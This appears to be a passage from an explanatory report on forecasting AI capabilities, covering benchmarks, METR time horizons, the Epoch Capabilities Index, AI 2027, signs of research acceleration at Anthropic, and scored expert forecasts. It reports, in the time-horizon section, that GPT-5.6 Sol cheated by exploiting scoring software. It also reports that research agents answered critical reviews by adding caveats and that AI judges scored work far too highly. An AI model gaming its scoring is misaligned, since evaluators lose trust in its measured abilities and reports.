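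The index also compares AI with a professional in each field. Hardly anyone could design a ring, animate an advertisement and draw up a floor plan to that standard, so an ordinary person might score below 15.8%. On the other hand, the index leaves out work that involves talking to clients. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores on such tests would not show that AI could take over a whole profession, because the tasks are already well defined and largely self-contained.

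### Research questions without an answer key

Defining the task is a large part of research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days for each question, $3,000 of model use, web access and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agent's results as they would a conference submission.

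The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors scored the agents' two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents proposed directions much like the authors' own but abandoned them after trials on small or artificial datasets. They asked AI reviewers for criticism dozens of times, and no review recommended acceptance. The reviews raised many of the faults the authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half of their budget for model use. GPT-5.6 Sol, working on one of the questions with OpenAI's own software, failed in nearly all the same ways.

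These failures are relevant to reasoning because the agents had to decide what evidence would settle a question and recognise when an approach had stopped working. They also had the time and money to try again. In mathematics, Lean rejects a faulty step and the model has to replace it, but an agent can respond to a critical review by adding a caveat and carrying on.

The evidence is limited to two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions. The graders may also have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues compared the agents with a conference standard, not with people who had the same six days. NeurIPS rejects about three quarters of the papers it receives, so failing to meet that standard doesn't place the agents below most researchers. Kirgis and colleagues chose their method because ordinary peer review is erratic. When NeurIPS had two committees judge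 the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer could therefore submit many AI-written papers and announce only the accepted ones.

### The laboratories' own figures

AI companies report much more progress in automating their own work.

| Claim | What it covers | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude wrote over 80% of merged code in May 2026 | Code that Anthropic accepted into its own software | Anthropic |
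| Anthropic: Claude "leads" 26% of AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February | Work that Claude leads while people supervise | Anthropic, with its own models making the ratings |
| OpenAI: an "automated research intern" by September 2026 | Well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction | OpenAI |

No outsider has checked these figures, and even if they are accurate, each covers less than its headline suggests. A share of code doesn't measure a share of the work, as the gap between commits and releases shows. Whether Claude "leads" a project depends on the threshold used by the raters, which were Anthropic's own models. AI judges scored work much too highly on the Remote Labor Index, though the tasks there were different. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than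 half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

OpenAI's claim is compatible with the two rejected papers, since it concerns well-defined tasks and Kirgis and colleagues tested earlier models on open-ended ones. The researchers also noticed that OpenAI had advertised GPT-5.6 Sol's help in training a smaller model, which it said saved researchers several weeks, but had not mentioned this help in the release's 81-page technical document.

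Employees' estimates of their own productivity gains are weak evidence. O'Reilly, the technology publisher, describes a survey in which 132 Anthropic engineers reported a 50% gain, but METR's programmers also reported a gain while working more slowly. Epoch AI made an outside estimate by studying 41 main contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It asked language models how long each merged change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of such work on 8% of their working days, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch treats these estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less, or built it differently.

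### Ability, usefulness and adoption

In the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argue that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, in which people and organisations change how they work, and say that each moves at its own speed. Factories gained little from electric motors for some forty years, until their owners rearranged the buildings and the work to suit the motors.

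Another of their examples is a tool that the American hospital software company Epic sold to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in an independent hospital study. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already found. Hospitals adopted the tool before anyone had established that it worked, so adoption can also happen faster than a product's abilities justify.

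People who expect faster change reply that slow adoption is weak evidence about ability. The electric motor worked throughout those forty years, and an observer who judged it by factory output would have underrated it. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this, since they also separate ability from adoption, but it weakens any argument that AI cannot reason because productivity statistics have barely moved. It also leaves open how quickly AI companies will use their own models, since they can do so without waiting for regulators or persuading customers.

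Still, anyone can blame slow adoption for a disappointing result, so that explanation needs evidence too. Narayanan and Kapoor both worked on the study of the two NeurIPS papers, and its result suits their view. But slow adoption can't explain that result, because the agents worked alone and no organisation had to change.

### Finding the cause of a failure

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, including newer versions of those two, met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

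That is good evidence that these models can't yet do Epoch's work unaided, but it doesn't show what they lack. The tasks require a model to gather its own context, and a new employee who didn't know the house style might fail some too. An evaluator could give the model the documents and unwritten rules that a colleague would know, then run the task again.

If the model still fails, repeating the task helps show whether it is unreliable or lacks a needed ability. An unreliable model will tend to fail at different steps, whereas one that lacks an ability should keep failing at the same step. If the finished work is good but waits a week for approval, the organisation is causing the delay.

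Successes are easier to interpret than failures. When Fable 5 delivers a project that a client would accept, it must have had the abilities the project required, though the client still can't tell whether it reasoned as a person would.

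## Projecting capability trends forward

Benchmark scores and workplace trials describe systems that already exist. To say what later systems will do, and when, a forecaster has to extend a trend past the last measurement. That is reasonable to the extent that four conditions hold:

- researchers have measured the same thing in the same way throughout;
- an earlier version of the trend line predicted results that came in later;
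- whatever caused the growth is likely to continue;
- the projection does not go far beyond the range of the data.

A projection can break one of these rules and still come true. Gordon Moore had only a handful of data points in 1965, but he had good engineering reasons to think manufacturers could keep shrinking the components on a chip.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the trend people most often extend towards human-level AI. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people typically take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

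METR has specialists attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and computer security, with the same instructions the model will get. According to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, it paid them extra for speed or success, and an attempt failed if the person gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran past eight hours. METR uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, so a task that one person completes in one hour and another in four counts as a two-hour task.

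The model then attempts every task, currently six times. Software scores the attempts, and people review any that look like cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of task length, which amounts to

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes people time $t$, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

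The approach works because how long a task takes people is a good predictor of whether a model will fail it. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that models at the time almost always completed tasks that took people under four minutes and rarely completed those that took over four hours. METR attributes this to models having trouble stringing many steps together, even though they mostly have the skills for single steps.

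The name "time horizon" causes misunderstandings, several of which METR corrects in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The two hours in a two-hour horizon are how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish several times faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks. On tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were also new to each project, so an experienced employee might need much less time for the same work.

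### From twelve hours to a working month

METR puts Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, the figure that *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) uses in a similar projection. The number of doublings between them is

$$\log_2\frac{167}{12} \approx 3.8$$

The date then depends on how long each doubling takes. METR's Time Horizon 1.1 update (2026) gives 196 days for the whole series since 2019 and 89 days for models since 2024. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) had suggested a doubling time between these two, four months, for 2024.

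| Doubling time | Implied horizon in early December 2026 | Date it reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | about 130 hours | January 2027 |
| 4 months | about 70 hours | May 2027 |
| 196 days | about 35 hours | February 2028 |

Only the 12-hour figure comes from tests of a model. The 3.8 doublings are a calculation, and each date is based on the assumption that one past rate will continue.

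The exponential trend has held up better than any particular growth rate. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every seven months and projected that AI would be able to do many month-long software tasks within five years. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025. At that rate, the best model a year later would have had a horizon of a little over three hours. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, so the horizon had doubled roughly every three months.

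A similar forecast failed even faster. Researchers used data up to April 2026 to project the time horizon of models working without a written chain of thought, and their median prediction was that it could exceed seven minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes, though the estimate is rough because Astra solves nearly everything in the test. So a trend fitted to many years of data can be too slow if something has recently changed. But relying on the most recent rate is also risky, because it comes from fewer models and could reflect a temporary burst.

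The projection also goes far beyond the data. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks, and a working month is ten times that. METR published new measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says METR added much longer tasks and found some abilities still improving exponentially. The rows of the table already differ by a factor of almost four, so longer tasks should help show which row is nearest the truth.

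### What the horizon leaves out

A 50% success rate is a low standard for most work. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. If the formula above fits GPT-5 at every task length, its horizon at 99% would be about half a minute. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks.

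Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) suggests that the gap arises because an agent runs a constant risk of a fatal mistake for every minute the task would take a person. LeCun's argument about compounding errors is the same, except that it counts tokens instead of minutes. A constant risk would make the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% horizon, or 44 minutes for GPT-5, but the measured figure is only 25 minutes.

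METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates, so a stricter standard mostly delays the projected date. Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about four hours in early 2026. If that horizon doubles every four months, it would reach a working month around the start of 2028, about eight months after the 50% horizon does.

The estimates are least certain for long tasks, which matter most to the projection. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. Its 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon runs from 170 to 729 minutes, which is more than two doublings. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the older set had only 14 tasks in the range that decided the leading models' scores, mostly in machine learning and computer security, and that AI companies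 train their models on such tasks.

The choice of tasks also affects the measured rate of growth. When METR revised its task set, GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed.

Errors in the human times seem to affect the horizons more than their growth rate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for failed attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. That would move the projected date by 1.2 doublings, or nearly five months at the four-month rate. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR may have assigned faster people to the harder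 tasks, which would change the growth rate itself.

How cheating is scored can matter more than any of this. In June 2026 METR reported a horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol of about 11 hours if attempts in which the model cheated, for instance by exploiting the scoring software, counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Another way of scoring them gave about 71 hours. The lowest and highest figures are at least 4.6 doublings apart, which is more than the gap between Opus 4.6's horizon and a working month.

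Even an accurate time horizon applies only to certain kinds of work. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but at very different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. In its tests, models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when software checked it. The November update included tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America, models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A projected horizon of 167 hours would therefore mean an even chance of finishing a self-contained, checkable software task that takes a newcomer a month, not the ability to do an employee's job for a month.

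### How a metric can create or hide a jump

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow, which would make extrapolation hopeless. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford argued that many of these jumps come from the scoring rule. Suppose a model must produce a ten-token answer, gets each token right with probability $p$, and earns credit only if the whole answer is right. Its expected score is

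$$A = p^{10}$$

If a model has an independent probability $p$ of getting each token right, it gets a ten-token answer entirely right with probability $p^{10}$. As $p$ rises from 70% to 80%, 90% and 99%, the model's score rises from 3% to 11%, 35% and 90%. Anyone who saw only the scores might think the model had suddenly learned the task, though its accuracy on each token had improved steadily. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, the apparent jumps in GPT-3's arithmetic mostly became smooth curves.

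The jump is still real for someone who needs the whole answer. A bank, for example, can't use a sum with only nine of its ten digits correct. But forecasters who count only complete answers may report no progress for years and then be astonished by a change they could have seen coming in the partial scores.

Time horizons can mislead in the same way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model improving at a steady pace would therefore get through the easier range quickly, and its time horizon would seem to jump.

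The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids depending on a single set of tasks. No one benchmark is much use for comparing GPT-4 with Astra, because any test that one finds challenging is far too hard or too easy for the other. Epoch AI therefore links many benchmarks through the models that took more than one of them. It fits an ability $C_m$ for each model, and a difficulty $D_b$ and steepness $\alpha_b$ for each benchmark, so that

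$$\text{score}_{mb} \approx \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

The resulting scale can cover many years, but its units have no meaning outside it, and no value on it marks human level. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year would then mean a doubling every 4.3 months, close to the four-month rate. That agreement is reassuring, but the two measures aren't fully independent, since both rely heavily on tasks with checkable answers.

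An overall index can also hide a jump like Astra's on ARC-AGI-3, since Astra's ECI score is only four points above GPT-5.6 Sol's. It hides differences between fields too. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Epoch's separate indices put Astra at 170 for mathematics but only 164 for software engineering. The two models that lead the overall index were also among those that fell short in Hong's tests of real work.

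Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on several measures, including the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), around when the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without checkable answers.

### AI 2027 and doublings that get shorter

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company's AI systems take over its programming and then its research, and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. The forecast behind it started from METR's data but did not simply continue the exponential. In one version each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes time $T$, then infinitely many take

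$$T + 0.9T + 0.81T + \dots = \frac{T}{1 - 0.9} = 10T$$

With a first doubling of four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months.

An infinite horizon is less absurd than it sounds, because a person who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year one without learning much more. Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that later doublings should therefore be easier for AI as well. But their formula doesn't include the starting horizon, so a model that can do one-minute tasks and a model that can do one-hour tasks would both reach an infinite horizon in 40 months if their next doubling took four. A physicist who blogs as titotal made this objection in 2025, and it is serious because the date depends more on the assumed shape of the curve than on the data. METR had also found that an exponential fitted the horizons up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, a curve that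 reaches infinity at a fixed date. The faster growth since then weakens that evidence, but a single increase in the rate isn't the same as doublings that keep getting shorter.

The scenario gives a reason for expecting them to get shorter, which is that AI will speed up the research that improves AI. A simple model shows what this requires. Suppose AI does all the research, let $R$ be the amount of research done so far, and suppose that the AI systems it has produced do new research at the rate

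$$\frac{dR}{dt} = R^{\,r}$$

Each doubling of $R$ then takes $2^{1-r}$ times as long as the previous one. If $r$ is 1.2, each takes 13% less time and progress explodes. If $r$ is 0.8, because new ideas get harder to find, each takes 15% longer and progress slows even with no human holding it back. Nobody can measure $r$ for fully automated research yet, because none exists. The equation also assumes that more AI researchers always produce more research, but they may have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

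### Signs of acceleration at Anthropic

The best evidence that such a loop has begun comes from four METR researchers who spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They reported on 5 November that scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. They attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but called that figure very uncertain (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

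These findings aren't equally well supported. The rise in scores was measured, though on tasks that are easy to check. METR suggests that the index may overstate the real improvement and that the earlier rate may have been unusually low. The 80% is a judgement, and outsiders can't check most of what it relies on. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

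Even the shape of the curve is open to dispute. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that, judging by released models alone, progress could have been steady apart from a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos. Three newer unreleased models point to a steeper line. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the chart in several ways and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also matched the data well. This matters for forecasting because a steeper slope may continue, whereas a jump need not happen again.

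The explanation is also disputed. Naam points out that much of Anthropic's faster progress came from catching up with the best models elsewhere, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of it. This is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, since a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. OpenAI shows less sign of acceleration. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 a year on Epoch's since late 2024.

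In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. The estimate may still be consistent with a doubling of overall progress. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast, because the remaining 45% would take up nearly all the time.

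Experiments give better evidence. METR randomly assigned researchers to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 while they tried to make the same training program run faster. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times over an earlier model. The experiment was a pilot with a single task, in which anyone can tell within minutes whether a change helped, and researchers can't tell that quickly whether they chose the right thing to research.

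The Anthropic report nevertheless changed some forecasts sharply. Kokotajlo had moved his dates later since publishing the scenario, but he said it now seemed that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Ajeya Cotra of METR said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, and called for far more concrete evidence.

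A doubling of the pace doesn't by itself imply either date. If Anthropic continues at twice its old speed for the next three years, it will make six years' worth of progress at the old rate. If its speed instead doubles again each year, to four times and then eight times the old rate, it will make 14 years' worth. One year of data isn't enough to tell which will happen. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi also says that small differences in acceleration can change the dates dramatically, but still considers superintelligence in 2027 a realistic possibility.

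### Time horizons on real research tasks

Naam argues that the charts are wrong about the present. From the companies' own data, he estimates that AI completes real research tasks 80% of the time only on tasks that would take a person up to about 16 minutes, for OpenAI, or nine minutes, for Google. The 80% horizons projected from ECI scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

Part of that gap was predictable. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam mentions an estimate that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applies, the remaining gap is three- or fourfold, or at most two doublings. With a doubling every four months, real work would be about eight months behind the benchmark. That would be an important correction, but not enough to discredit the trend.

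Naam's stronger claim is that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the charts predict. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allows a rough check over a longer period. From March to October, the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's formula to these figures, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths, gives the following horizons.

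| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| 80% | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

By this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, while the 80% horizon barely grew. The calculation is inexact because it uses only two ranges of task length, and the 80% figures lie well outside both. But it suggests that Naam and the forecasters he criticises could both be describing the data correctly. Agents became much better at occasionally finishing long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. The 50% horizon may be more relevant to a researcher who can run 16 agents and keep the best result, but someone who can't check the result needs the 80% horizon or a stricter one.

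OpenAI warns that employees may also have given agents different work as the models improved. If that work was harder, success rates would understate how much the models had improved.

### Chips, power and money

The horizon has grown while companies rapidly increased their spending on computing, so a projection that continues the trend also assumes that spending keeps growing rapidly. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing used for the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. They thought this could last until 2030, when a run could be about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's. They expected electricity supply to be the tightest limit, followed by chip production. If growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, any given increase in computing would take twice as long, and a horizon that depended only on computing would double every eight months instead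 of every four.

Money may run out before electricity does. Another Epoch study from 2024 found that the cost of training the leading models had grown by a factor of 2.4 each year since 2016. At that rate, the cost of training a leading model would rise from $1 billion to about $80 billion in five years, and investors would have to expect to earn that back.

One source of recent growth may already be close to its limit. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* attributes the faster doubling since 2024 to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and developers strengthen whatever led to correct answers. Developers could increase reinforcement learning tenfold without using much more computing in total when it took 1% of the computing budget, but once it takes half, it can at most double unless the whole budget grows. The post therefore forecast slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Newsroom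 America's account of METR's November results suggests that growth had not clearly slowed yet, at least on checkable tasks.

Better methods could compensate for slower growth in computing, and AI might help to find them. METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of a major shortage of ideas, computing or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it said that it was not confident and had changed its view several times during the assessment. Even if METR is right, its judgment covers only the January and May 2027 dates for a month-long horizon, not the February 2028 date or any of the superintelligence dates that depend on research continuing to accelerate after that.

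## Surveys of experts and forecasts that have been scored

A forecaster who extends a trend line still has to decide which growth rate will last and how far to trust the measurements, so every date for human-level AI depends partly on judgement. Researchers have collected many such judgements, and some can now be checked against what happened.

### The database of 95 predictions

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed the 95 that gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, using the midpoint of a range, the year to which someone had given a 50% chance, or the median answer of a group. This made very different statements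 comparable, but a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists appears to count as one prediction, the same as a journalist's guess.

The predicted dates were commonly fifty years apart. Predictions of 16 to 25 years ahead were the most common, making up 21 of the 62 labelled "expert" and 13 of the 33 labelled "non-expert". One explanation is that a date about twenty years away makes a researcher's work sound important but won't embarrass them during their career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes-Garreau law, the claim that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. The data did not support it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

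The claim that experts and non-experts looked alike rested on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column showing who was an expert. The 62 "expert" entries were apparently those whose method was "expert authority", which roughly means an expert's intuition without further reasons. Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil and three others were therefore in both groups, depending on whether they had given reasons each time. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the mistake because he and Armstrong had shared their data. AI Impacts (2015), Grace's research group, had already published an edited version of the dataset.

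Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the predictors' occupations.

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

People working on general AI expected it sooner than any other group did, although Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". They may have known more, or people who expect general AI soon may be more likely to work on it.

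The database is also a poor sample of the field. Muehlhauser examined 65 of its individual forecasts and found that about 70% came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Only three of the forecasts were published between 1971 and 1992, two of them by Hans Moravec.

Muehlhauser concluded that some but not all of the founders expected human-level machines within a few decades, and that after about 1973 few experts discussed them as a medium-term possibility. The 1972 survey was consistent with this, and the next expert survey he knew of on the question was from 2005. The popular saying that researchers have always promised human-level AI in twenty years is therefore wrong about a large part of the field's history.

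### Contests with known outcomes

Forecasts of test scores are easier to assess because the results are known within a few years. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had professional forecasters predict the best scores AI would reach on four benchmarks by June 2022.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (school competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
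| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Classifying pictures altered to fool the program | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest began. The forecasters expected it to reach about 52% in June 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly optimistic. Minerva, a Google model, nearly reached that score three years early. But progress on the altered pictures was slower than expected, so even in this contest the forecasters did not always underestimate progress.

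The Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament between June and October 2022. Participants included specialists in AI and other subjects, as well as superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. One question was whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters' median probability was 2.3% and the AI specialists' was 8.6%. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal standard.

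A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score,

$$B = (p - o)^2$$

where $p$ is the probability given and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. On the Olympiad question the superforecasters scored 0.95 and the specialists 0.84, while somebody who had said 50% would have scored 0.25. A single miss proves little, because events with a 2.3% chance do happen about once in 43 times.

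The same forecasters also missed on three benchmarks. Superforecasters gave probabilities of about 9%, 7% and 20% to the results that models achieved on MATH, MMLU and a reading test by mid-2025, and specialists gave 21%, 25% and 44%. Better language models raised all four results, so the forecasters probably made one large mistake about language models that affected every answer. If the four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied about a 1-in-32,000 chance of all four happening.

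The specialists came closer on these questions, but the institute found no significant difference in accuracy between them and the superforecasters across all the tournament's subjects. It also found no clear link between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risks. A good record of predicting next year's benchmark scores may therefore be weak evidence that someone's forecast for 2050 is reliable.

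### How *AI 2027* has done so far

*AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027, included many predictions that readers could check much earlier. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress during 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. In July 2026 they added that newer data suggested about 75%.

OpenAI's valuation shows what such a figure means. It was $300 billion when the scenario appeared in April 2025. The scenario predicted that the leading company would reach $500 billion in June, after about two months. OpenAI took about six months, so its valuation grew at roughly a third of the predicted pace. But its annualised revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of the year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

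Combining such different quantities takes judgement. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category, but a simple average over individual predictions would have given 75% from the start, and the median would have been 84%. They graded their own predictions, but they published a spreadsheet of the predictions and outcomes and put the less flattering average in their headline. They had also drawn the curve on their original graph incorrectly, which complicates the record. METR's 80% time horizon had grown at 0.66 times the pace of that curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of their model.

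Their largest overestimate for a benchmark was on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repairs. They predicted 85% by mid-2025, and the best model scored 74.5%. Respondents to a separate survey predicted 88% by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 81%. Some of that error may be due to the test, because OpenAI's audit implied that a model could honestly score at most about 84%, and both groups had predicted more than that. But the survey's respondents underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two.

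At 65% of the predicted pace, the events predicted for the 33 months from the scenario's publication to the end of 2027 would take about 51 months, which puts superintelligence in mid-2029. At 75%, they would take 44 months, which puts it around December 2028. But the predictions graded so far concern products, revenue and benchmark scores in the scenario's opening months. The predicted dates for most of its distinctive claims, such as AI replacing human researchers, have not arrived, and getting the early months roughly right is only modest evidence for those claims.

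The group's own dates have moved a good deal. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought forward Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. They define this as an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Part of the change came from faster measured progress, and part from a lower requirement. Kokotajlo had thought an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years, but after seeing Claude Opus 4.6 he decided one year would be enough. At four months per doubling, that decision alone moves the date about six months earlier. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in August that nobody knows which time horizon, if any, would be enough, and began using estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers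 instead. Their dates changed only slightly.

METR's report on Anthropic changed the forecasts again in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help, a speedup that came five months earlier than in the scenario. Less than three months before, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speedup by November at under 4%. They now expect AI to surpass a company's whole human research staff in 2027, and give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

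Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, was also surprised. He had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, thezvi notes. But the speed-up is itself an estimate, so these forecasts don't yet have a known outcome, unlike the Olympiad forecasts. The new dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows development, so a pause would leave them untested.

### Surveys that ask for a date

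AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences three times. Each time, it asked some about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others about "full automation of labour", meaning that for any occupation, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than people. The table gives the years by which the combined answers imply a 50% chance of each.

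| Survey | Respondents | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

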